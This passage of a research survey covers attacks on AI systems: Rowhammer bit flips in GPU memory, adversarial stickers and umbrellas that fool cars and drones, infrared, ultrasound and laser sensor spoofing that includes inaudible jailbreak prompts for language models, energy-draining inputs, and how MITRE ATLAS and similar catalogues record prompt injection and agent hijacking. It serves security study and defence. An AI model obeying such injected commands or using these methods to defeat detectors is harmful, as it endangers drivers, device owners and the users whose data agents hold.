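Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let it repair small errors. On the A6000, it appears to repair one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, causing ECC to change the wrong bit. In 2025, Lin and colleagues considered ECC an effective defence against GPUHammer. ECC reserved about 6% of the card's memory and slowed AI tasks by 3% to 10%.

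GPUThor shows that ECC isn't enough on this card. With error correction on, Lin, Qu and colleagues found 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair and one that it repaired wrongly. They could crash the card about once an hour and, after about four days of preparation, took control of the host computer. A crash is still better for the user than silently wrong answers, and ECC repairs the isolated flips that ruined the five classifiers in 2025. The team tested ECC on only one of their four cards because the cloud provider didn't let them switch it on for the other three.

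Most modern memory also has a refresh defence, which tracks busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overwhelm it with decoy rows. This worked against the memory in both GPUHammer and the real CoarseHammer test. Newer designs that count every row's activations should be much harder to bypass, but they need new hardware.

A program can also look for flipped bits by rechecking a hash or similar checksum of the weights while the model runs. Some published checksum defences protect only the weights that a gradient-guided attack would choose, so they leave most or all of the numbers that CoarseHammer attacks unchecked. Checking the high-precision blocks as well would improve these defences and should add little overhead because the blocks are so small. The model could still give wrong answers between checks.

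Range restriction cuts off unusually large values inside the network. A version called Ranger did not change CoarseHammer's success rate under ideal placement. Quantized models already cut their values off at nearly the same limits, and the attack works by holding an output at one of those limits. Stricter limits reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5% but left it above 96% on the other five models tested.

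Aegis adds exits throughout the network and randomly chooses which one gives each answer, so damage near one exit shouldn't affect them all. The 2019 gradient-guided attack needed up to 38.4 times as many flips against this defence. Against CoarseHammer, Aegis only raised the median on ResNet18 from four flips to six, because most targets were so early in the network that nearly every exit depended on them. Even after Abumandour and colleagues trained the exits to cope with CoarseHammer's flips, 99% of attack runs succeeded, with a median of ten flips.

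Keeping different programs' data physically apart in memory would stop these attacks whichever bits they target. Two systems that do this are ZebRAM, which can use up to 50% of the memory, and Citadel, which uses 7.2% on average. On some NVIDIA GPUs, the owner can divide the memory between customers or reserve the whole card for one. Either option would block GPUHammer, which requires the attacker's and victim's data to share a section of memory.

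### Where are the conditions most likely to hold?

Shared servers suit these attacks best, because cloud customers can take turns on the same GPU and some providers let them switch error correction off. However, many large models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, where neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced flips. A small company running a quantized model on a shared workstation card or an ordinary server is probably more exposed than a leading AI company.

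On a phone, the attacker's program could be an app that the owner installs. Phone memory can be vulnerable, since it had the lowest flip threshold in the tests above. An older attack, Drammer, also used Rowhammer to gain control of mobile devices. But the experiments in this section didn't attack a model on a phone. An app would have to get the model's most sensitive numbers onto weak cells, and a phone with a separate AI chip may not keep them in main memory.

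A car computer is a less likely target because drivers can't usually install arbitrary programs on the system that controls the driving. An attacker would normally have to break into that system first, and might then have easier ways to cause harm. The risk also depends on the car's memory, which these studies didn't test.

The attacks described here are all demonstrations or simulations by researchers, and they don't show whether criminals have tried anything similar. A real attack could be hard to recognize because the model's file usually stays intact and reloading clean weights removes the flipped bits, so the owner might blame a software bug or a faulty memory chip. Companies may also see little urgency. Google's reward for the GPUBreach report was $600, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*, compared with as much as $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. For now, a criminal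 who could hammer a shared GPU would probably rather take over the whole computer than spoil a model's answers.

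## How are cameras, microphones and edge chips attacked through their inputs?

An attacker who can't alter a device's files or memory may still be able to put something in front of its camera or play a sound near its microphone. Whether that causes harm depends on several later steps. When a car approaches a stop sign, for example, an image sensor turns light from the sign into voltages, which circuits convert into pixel values. A model, often a quantized one on a small chip, checks each frame for signs. Other software combines the results over time and decides whether to warn the driver or brake.

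| Stage | Possible attack | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | A printed patch on a sign, a patterned umbrella | Repeated looks from different distances |
| The sensor | Infrared light, ultrasound, laser pulses | Filters, coded laser pulses |
| Wiring and signal processing | Radio waves that corrupt the pixel data | Software that detects corrupted frames |
| The model on its chip | Computed perturbations, inputs that waste energy | Limits on time and energy |
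| Tracking and action | False results that persist from frame to frame | Memory, consistency checks, other sensors |

### Patches that work from many angles

A perturbation computed for one photograph may fail on the street, where the camera's view changes constantly. A sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, so fine detail disappears. Attackers therefore optimize a printed pattern over many simulated views:

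minimize the average of L(F(T(x + d)), t) over many random changes T

The other symbols mean the same as in the first section. Each T is a random mix of distance, angle and lighting, applied to the sign with the pattern already on it. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. The pattern can use any printable colour but must stay within the patch.

RP2, a well-known early attack from 2018, used stickers on road signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's system. Both attacks make a model misread or miss the sign, unlike the written commands to robots described in an earlier section.

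### Thirty attacks on four cars

Most studies of such patches tested academic models, not cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four popular cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). The cars came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four.

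Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' own models and built each attack on two open models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, open model, car and sign. Every attack used stickers meant to hide the sign from the car. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

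| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack that performed best in the laboratory never worked on these cars. In both successful combinations, stickers hid the stop sign from the same car's detector on all three runs. The other three cars were never fooled, so the 6.67% average doesn't describe any of the cars well.

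The original authors hadn't released their code, so the team rebuilt all three attacks. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better on the models they were designed for, and poor copying therefore probably doesn't explain the failures.

### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues showed each of four parked cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. Tracking software typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

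With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognize the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose a car has five separate chances to recognize a sign, and an attack works on each with a probability of 50%:

hiding a real sign: 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

creating a false sign: 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

Many papers instead report the average over all distances, which can be very misleading. The researchers tested the three hiding attacks on academic models whose weights the attacker had, then calculated how often each would succeed against a car with memory.

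| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| With memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly at 20 metres or more, but the model usually recognized it between 5 and 10 metres, which is enough for a car that remembers the signs it detects. For SIB, which can also create false signs, the calculated success rate on unfamiliar models was 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for creating them. The team didn't test false signs on the cars, but should, because a false stop sign could make a car brake suddenly.

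Sign memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' models and the open models probably matter too.

The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has far fewer chances to recognize the sign at the higher speed.

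A car may not behave dangerously even when its model misses an object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail once tracking, planning and control were included. Newer systems that turn camera images directly into a driving path have fewer steps where an error might be corrected. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested one such system, DiffusionDrive, in simulation, where a patch raised the rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%.

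### An umbrella that pulls in a drone

Some drones follow a person by drawing a box around them in the camera's picture. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the box shrinks to half its proper size, a drone 12 metres away moves in to about 6 metres.

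The researchers first attacked tracking models whose weights they had. Umbrellas with a cascading pattern, which keeps shrinking the tracker's bounding box as the drone approaches, brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, while simpler patterns never did. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand in these trials.

They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to the drones' models.

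| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

The team also demonstrated that a person can catch a drone with a net gun at 9 metres. These results are more worrying than those for the cars because the attack affected all three products and changed how they flew.

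However, only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looked like a standing person. On recorded video, patterns of this simpler type scored 33.9% on average, slightly below the 36.0% for a plain photo of the person being tracked. An ordinary printed figure might also fool some drones, although the photo did much worse when the person and place changed.

A drone could check whether the box behaves plausibly over time. PercepGuard, a defence that does this, detected the basic attack 60.7% of the time, but only 2.8% after the researchers designed the pattern to evade it. VOGUES also compares the box with the person's pose. It detected 52.4% of the adapted attacks, but it raised a false alarm for an ordinary umbrella 66.3% of the time, so owners would probably switch it off when it rains.

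### Light that only the camera picks up

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on transparent film and used an infrared torch to project it onto road signs. The equipment cost less than $50. The attack could make a classifier mistake a sign for a particular other sign, and succeeded up to 100% of the time, including in tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. To design the pattern, the attacker needs the classifier's probability for each sign, perhaps from a car's debugging interface.

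In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning arm of infrared lights in front of a sign. An attacker can switch the lights on remotely when a chosen car approaches. The team tested 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres, so a car that stores the signs it detects might already have recognized the sign from further away.

The spinning display works only at dusk or at night, because the camera's exposure has to last at least one full turn. If the arm turns 50 times a second, the exposure must last at least 1/50 of a second. In daylight, cameras use much shorter exposures and capture only part of the pattern.

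A filter that blocks infrared light addresses both attacks at the camera. But according to Zimmer and colleagues, carmakers often leave it out because it adds cost and makes cameras worse in low light. The researchers instead propose software that looks for infrared patterns on signs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, reached up to 99%.

### Ultrasound that becomes speech

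AudioHijack hides its changes in a recording, but an attacker can also use the microphone's own distortion to create a command. In 2017, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used this method to send voice commands that people couldn't hear. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to its input, but a real one adds a small squared term:

output = A × input + B × input²

To make a microphone record a 2 kHz tone, which is within the range of speech, an attacker can use the tone to vary the strength of a 25 kHz ultrasound signal. The resulting signal contains frequencies of 23, 25 and 27 kHz. Squaring in the microphone creates new frequencies at the sums and differences of these, including 27 − 25 = 2 kHz. A filter in the device then removes everything above the range of human hearing and leaves the 2 kHz tone. The same process works for a whole spoken sentence.

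The 2017 team tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. Their commands started a video call on an iPhone and changed the navigation in an Audi. Early attacks had limited range. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. By 2019, an array of ultrasonic speakers had extended the range to 7.6 metres, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

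These methods worked for short commands such as "turn on airplane mode", but longer speech came through too distorted. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how microphones distort such signals and altered the sound in advance to cancel the distortion. This let them send long jailbreak prompts to language models through ordinary speakers, using frequencies from 17 to 22 kHz. In the best case, a commercial model responded to 94% of the prompts without refusing.

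In a listening test, people couldn't distinguish the hidden prompt from background sound. But *DolphinAttack* had avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them, so the newer attack may be audible to some people.

A filter placed before the microphone's amplifier can reduce the effect, but *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that altering commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice. Software can instead look for traces of the distortion, as *DolphinAttack* did with a simple classifier. Asking the user to confirm risky actions would also help, however the command reached the microphone.

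### Lasers against lidar, radio waves against cameras

Many self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A reflection that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. An attacker can fire extra pulses at the sensor to make it detect an object that isn't there, or flood it with pulses so that it misses the real reflections from a pedestrian.

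Lidar spoofing attacks are hard to sustain against a moving car because the laser has to stay on the sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system to do this, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at NDSS in 2025. An infrared camera detects the light the lidar emits, a motor turns to follow the lidar, and a set of lasers fires at it. The system could aim at a car from 110 metres away. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h.

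The researchers drove a car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane, on a straight private road. At 60 km/h, their attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car needs roughly that distance to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time.

Some newer lidars send pairs of pulses with varying gaps, which helps the sensor reject pulses from other sources. The researchers developed a second attack for these lidars. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that closer range, so the attack may have made no difference there.

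In a complete test, a small self-driving vehicle with an older type of lidar crashed into an inflatable car at 5 km/h. A false wall made the same vehicle stop from 15 km/h. The team didn't test a self-driving vehicle at road speed, and commercial robotaxis may have extra protections.

The equipment is also expensive, and someone who only wants to cause a crash could use a simpler method, such as throwing a rock. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might choose lidar spoofing instead because they want to damage the reputation of self-driving cars. There seems to be no published case of a criminal using this or the other methods in this section.

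Mirrors are a cheaper way to attack lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect lidar beams, which could create a false obstacle or hide a real one. This disrupted the driving software Autoware. The attack requires no electronics and doesn't need to be aimed at a moving sensor.

Combining several kinds of sensor, known as sensor fusion, can help because a laser that fools the lidar doesn't hide a pedestrian from the camera. But the car's software has to give the camera enough weight. Sato and colleagues consider sensor fusion far from sufficient because the most automated cars rely heavily on lidar. They recommend that a car also check for the random-looking measurements their attack produces and slow down when it finds them.

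Sensor fusion works better when the second sensor is hard for an attacker to reach. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) aimed lasers at a vehicle's lidar to make the vehicle miscalculate its position. They compared the lidar's results with those of inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's movement directly and don't respond to laser light. This check detected the attacks and reduced the position error.

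Cameras can also be attacked through the wires between the image sensor and the processor, which can act as antennas. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes how an attacker with a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna can create false voltages in those wires and corrupt the picture. The result depends on the signal's frequency, duration and distance. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of interference to add rainbow-like colours that caused object detectors to make serious mistakes. An infrared filter can't stop this attack, because the interference affects the picture after the light has reached the sensor.

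### Does quantization stop a perturbation?

A developer might test a model at full precision and then ship an 8-bit version. The backdoors described in an earlier section exploit the difference between the two versions, but quantization can also affect ordinary perturbations. Rounding can reduce the gradient to zero, as the codebook in some audio models can, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the input.

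Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, got around this by building a copy of the model. They ran 50,000 pictures through a small quantized image classifier, recorded its answers, and trained a full-precision model to imitate it. The copy agreed with the original on about 83% of pictures. They then computed perturbations of at most 8/255 on the copy and applied them to both versions of the original.

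The table compares this attack with three older ones, which a 2024 study tested on the same type of model.

| Attack | Accuracy lost, quantized | Accuracy lost, full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed on a copy | 47.3 points | 44.6 points |
| ZOO, which estimates the gradient from queries | 0 points | 63.6 points |
| Square Attack with a small budget | 5.2 points | 82.2 points |
| Boundary Attack, which shrinks a large change step by step | 81.0 points | 80.6 points |

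Huckelberry and colleagues' attack did almost equally well on the quantized and unquantized versions of the model, although they describe it as specific to quantized hardware. ZOO and the Square Attack did much worse on the quantized version, so a developer who tests a quantized model with only those two attacks could wrongly conclude that it is safe. Quantization may still offer a little protection, since the Boundary Attack needed a larger change to the input to fool the quantized model.

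A second model detects whether a picture contains a person. Perturbations from the copy lowered its accuracy by only 10 to 13 points in either version. The researchers think a model with two possible answers is harder to fool because there are no other nearby categories to push a picture into.

Collecting the 50,000 answers would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip. The attacker needs physical access during that time, because the method feeds pictures directly into the device, bypassing the camera. The researchers suggest that someone could later use a copied model to design a number-plate sticker that stops a parking-fee camera from detecting the car. But the perturbations were digital, and a physical sticker would also have to keep working as distance and light change.

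Compiling a model should affect a perturbation even less than quantizing the model does, since the ordinary compilers discussed in an earlier section barely changed a model's outputs.

### Inputs that drain the battery

Some inputs take more work to process than others. For example, certain chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the model makes the chip do more calculations. In 2021, researchers introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to waste energy or time. The model's answer can still be correct, so the attack is easy to miss.

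An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to find inputs that make the model use more energy or time. Without the weights, they can try many variations and keep the ones that increase energy use or delay the most, but *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, notes that this can take a very long time, partly because the target slows down as the search succeeds.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) studied spiking neural networks, which do most of their work only when a signal arrives, so they suit devices with small batteries. For a speech model on Intel's Loihi 1 chip, inputs designed one at a time raised the energy per use by 58%, from 59 to 93 millionths of a joule. A single pattern that worked on any input raised it by 24%, to 73 millionths. The researchers calculated these figures from the number of operations and didn't measure the chip's power use.

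The 58% increase is a tiny amount of energy in absolute terms. For a gesture recognition model that runs once a second, the study estimates that the general pattern would waste about 7 watt-hours a year, less than half of what a typical phone battery holds. A phone's owner would never notice, but the same waste would empty a small sensor's coin cell in about five weeks.

An attacker can also tamper with a model during training. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) found that poisoned training data increased energy use and delay while the model stayed accurate. Pruning, which removes some of the model's less important parts, reduced both.

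*Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends defending against sponge inputs by stopping any calculation that exceeds a set limit on time or energy. This protects the battery but leaves the device without an answer for that input. A voice assistant can ask the user to repeat the request, but a car that abandons a camera frame has to rely on earlier frames or other sensors. An attacker who can make the car abandon many frames in a row can use the time limit to keep it from using its camera.

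## How do today's threat catalogues record these attacks?

Few security teams can follow research on everything from faint letters in photographs to spinning infrared lights. Many rely on a threat catalogue, a public, structured list of attack techniques. A catalogue gives each technique a name and a number, so a researcher, a software company and its customers can be sure they are discussing the same technique. A team can also check which of the listed attacks it would detect or stop. But a team working from a list probably won't test for attacks that are missing from it.

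The best-known threat catalogue for AI is ATLAS. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, started it in 2020 and modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's larger catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks.

### What an ATLAS entry contains

A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, calls these the "why" and the "how". ATLAS links techniques to mitigations (defences) and to case studies of whole attacks. The table shows how Ghostcommit, an attack that steals passwords through a picture in a code project, would fit this scheme.

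| Part | What it records | In Ghostcommit |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's aim at one stage | Credential Access: get the project's passwords |
| Technique | The method | Prompt injection |
| Sub-technique | A variant of the method | Indirect injection, through files the agent opens while working |
| Mitigation | A defence | Keep the password file out of the agent's reach |
| Case study | The attack from start to finish | The pull request, the picture, the hidden passwords in the new code |

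One attack usually involves several tactics. Getting the picture into the project would count as Initial Access, and getting the passwords out through the published code as Exfiltration. A defender who can't prevent one stage may still be able to block another.

Some ATLAS case studies are research projects, although Vectra AI describes the case studies as real-world attacks. For example, DeepPayload, the backdoor for phone apps, was a research project and has been a case study since 2021. The number of case studies therefore doesn't show how many attacks criminals have carried out.

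### The maturity grades

Until September 2025, an ATLAS technique known from one laboratory looked much the same as one that criminals used every week. Version 5.0.0 of the data added a field called technique maturity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
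- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

MITRE later added a filter to the website that lets users display only techniques with a certain grade. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the filter helps users prioritize emerging and mature threats.

The grades are easy to misread. These are some of them from the July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026):

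| Technique or sub-technique | Grade |
|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | Demonstrated |
| … Journals and Conference Proceedings | Feasible |
| … Pre-Print Repositories | Demonstrated |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Realized |
| … Datasets | Demonstrated |

Reading a journal has the lowest grade, even though it is about the easiest thing an attacker can do. The grade depends on the documented evidence for a technique, not on its difficulty or how often people use it. Criminals may well read journals without anyone documenting it.

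A general technique can also have a higher grade than one of its variants. Acquiring public AI artifacts is "realized", but acquiring datasets, one way of doing this, is only "demonstrated". This matters because ATLAS covers several of the attacks in the earlier sections only under a broader heading. If a criminal hides an instruction in an email, that is evidence for indirect prompt injection as a whole, but it doesn't show that anyone has hidden one in a photograph.

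### What ATLAS has been adding

ATLAS has grown quickly since MITRE introduced the grades:

| | Version 5.0.0, September 2025 | Version 5.4.0, February 2026 | A later count, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 112 | 140 | 170 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 32 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 | 57 |

The February figures come from *MITRE ATLAS*, an online guide, and the last column from the training company EC-Council. EC-Council reports 170 "techniques", a total that makes sense only if it includes sub-techniques. On that reading, the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by 52%. The number of case studies grew by 73%. The July 2026 release still had 16 tactics.

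Most of the additions that MITRE and its contributors describe concern agents. Version 5.0.0 added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, 11 of which are explicitly about agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory or changing its configuration. The other four cover prompt injections that wait for a trigger, and ways to take data or passwords from AI services and the document collections they search. None of the 15 is specific to images, sound, stored weights or sensors.

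The additions of early 2026 continued in the same direction. Zenity, an agent security company, describes five techniques it helped to shape, including stealing passwords through an agent's tools and using those tools to destroy data. Another, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages designed to lure an AI browser into clicking, copying or downloading something, including through visual cues. The pop-ups that fooled agents in *VPI-Bench* would fit this technique well, but Zenity's own example hides the instruction in a page's metadata, where a text filter could find it.

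MITRE's *Local AI Agent* defines a technique in which an attacker takes over an agent running on the victim's computer and gains the agent's access. This is the confused deputy problem from an earlier section. The entry is about the agent's permissions, not on-device models as its name might suggest, and it would apply just as well if the model ran in a data centre. The definition appears in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, which has not yet linked the technique to any artifacts (the files, processes and other objects that a defender can monitor).

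Agents are a reasonable priority, because companies are giving them access to email, code and money, and people have already tried to hijack them on GitHub. But the choice of topics probably also reflects who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations for the latest phase of work, in which the project helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The 16 include five banks, Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon and several security firms, but no carmaker and no company known mainly for phones or memory chips. Banks have much more reason to report attacks on their chatbots than to study how a sticker can make a model misread a stop sign.

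ATLAS is also updated faster now, with monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has produced its first Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing incidents soon after they happen. In February 2026, MITRE also published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The investigation mapped patterns from incidents to ATLAS techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. Faster updates help most when there is an incident to investigate. For attacks known only from papers, someone still has to read the papers and propose an entry.

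### ATT&CK

ATT&CK has a stricter entry requirement. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", so an attack shown only in the laboratory doesn't belong there, however well it works. When MITRE adds a technique against AI, someone has probably seen a real attacker try it.

Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK, released on October 13, 2026, added techniques that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled." An AI-focused technique targets an AI system, while an AI-enabled one uses AI against something else, as in the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure that the same release records. A Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents among the additions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense quotes an entry on attackers who query public AI services,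 in which AI is the attacker's tool.

The AI techniques are a small part of ATT&CK. They are all in its Enterprise section, which covers company networks and computers. That section grew from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in April to 227 and 479 in October, and not all nine extra entries concern AI. The Mobile section gained one technique, an old one that MITRE brought back, for delivering a malicious app by a route other than an official app store. An attacker would have to deliver a backdoored copy of a phone app this way, but the technique covers only the delivery, and an investigator who used it would still have no way to record that the malicious part was a neural network.

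### NIST, OWASP and embedded systems

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy that defines attacks and sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It doesn't record who used the attacks, so it can readily include laboratory attacks, but it has no equivalent of the maturity grades or the case studies.

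The November 2026 draft of its successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, adds a separate index for attacks on agents, according to NIST. The draft uses "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. Phone and chip makers can still ask for more coverage of hardware before comments close on December 18.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition, according to Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained*. In December 2025, OWASP added a top ten for agents, with the hijacking of an agent's goals in first place. A top ten is easier to remember than 170 techniques, and a developer can read it in an afternoon, but it has to leave out rare attacks. OWASP's lists also start from applications, so readers wouldn't expect them to cover an attack such as aiming a laser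 at a car.

MITRE's Embedded Systems Threat Matrix, announced in January 2026, looks better suited to such attacks. iThome's *MITRE*, a page of Chinese-language news reports, describes it as a dedicated ATT&CK-style framework for industrial equipment, robots and telecommunications equipment. A robot with a camera and a model on a small chip falls within that scope as a machine. Its makers could use the matrix to identify how attackers get into the device and ATLAS to identify what they do to the model, but they would have to combine the two themselves.

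### Identifiers for flaws

Two older systems describe weaknesses instead of attacks. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a number for one flaw in a particular product. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake behind such flaws. For example, a flaw that allows SQL injection in one product can get a CVE identifier, while SQL injection is one of the types listed in CWE.

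CVE works well when a product has a flaw that its developer can fix in a numbered release. For example, CVE-2024-34359 is a bug that let a malicious chat template run code on the user's computer, and users of the affected program could install a repaired version. The poisoned templates of Fogel and colleagues instead add a hidden instruction to the conversation. The software that runs them works as its developers intended, so installing a newer version doesn't help.

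Weaknesses in models fit even less well. Suppose someone finds a perturbation that fools many models because they share an encoder. The developer might have published the encoder years ago, and dozens of companies might have built products on it that resist the attack to different degrees. It isn't clear who should receive the report or how many CVEs to assign.

It is also hard to tell when such a weakness is fixed. With Anthropic's newer safeguards, 1.4% of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded. A CVE record normally lists which versions are affected and which aren't, but a model that resists most attacks and not all of them doesn't fit clearly into either group.

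Some image injections exploit an ordinary software flaw. Vertex AI Studio, for example, showed the user one version of a picture and gave the model another. Its developers could fix this by correcting the preview, so a CVE would suit this kind of problem.

A CVE shows that someone reported a flaw, and its severity score estimates how bad an attack could be. Neither shows that attackers have used the flaw, and researchers find many flaws before any criminal does. Vectra AI nevertheless cites CVEs for Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the coding tool Cursor, with severity scores from 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10, as evidence of active exploitation. Vectra AI sells security products, so it has a reason to present the danger as already here.

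CWE is better suited to weaknesses shared across products because its entries don't have to name a product. It has one entry for software that passes untrusted input into a language model's prompt (CWE-1427) and another for recognition systems that handle adversarial perturbations badly (CWE-1039). Both are still minor entries in a list that mostly covers ordinary software. iThome reports that the top four in the 2025 ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses were cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and missing authorization checks, all familiar web application problems.

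### Which attacks have an entry?

The next table gives the closest entry for each kind of attack. "General" marks an entry for ordinary cyberattacks that doesn't mention AI but would still fit. The NIST column uses the 2025 edition, since the new one is still a draft, and the OWASP column uses the 2025 list for language models. The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix has no column because it covers the equipment as a whole.

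| Attack | ATLAS | NIST | ATT&CK | OWASP | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image injection | LLM Prompt Injection; LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt Injection | CWE-1427 |
| Audio injection | The same two | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt Injection | CWE-1427 |
| Altered model files | Manipulate AI Model; AI Supply Chain Compromise | Model poisoning | Supply Chain Compromise (general) | Supply Chain; Data and Model Poisoning | CWE-345, unverified data; CWE-502, unsafe loading (both general) |
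| Memory bit flips | None found | None found | None found | None found | CWE-1256, with Rowhammer as an example (general) |
| Physical and sensor inputs | Evade AI Model; Physical Environment Access | Evasion | None found | None found | CWE-1039 |
| Energy attacks | Cost Harvesting; Denial of AI Service | Energy-latency attacks | Endpoint Denial of Service (general) | Unbounded Consumption | CWE-400, uncontrolled resource use (general) |

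ATLAS grades its own entries, but most of them are broader than the attacks in the left-hand column. The grades below therefore come from applying MITRE's three definitions directly to the evidence for each attack, and they may differ from the grades in ATLAS.

| Attack | Grade | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image injection | Demonstrated | Calendar data stolen through Gemini CLI; passwords copied into public code |
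| Audio injection | Demonstrated | A hidden command made a phone share its user's location |
| Altered model files | Demonstrated for changed answers, arguably realized for malicious code | Backdoored models in real phone apps; malicious files on Hugging Face |
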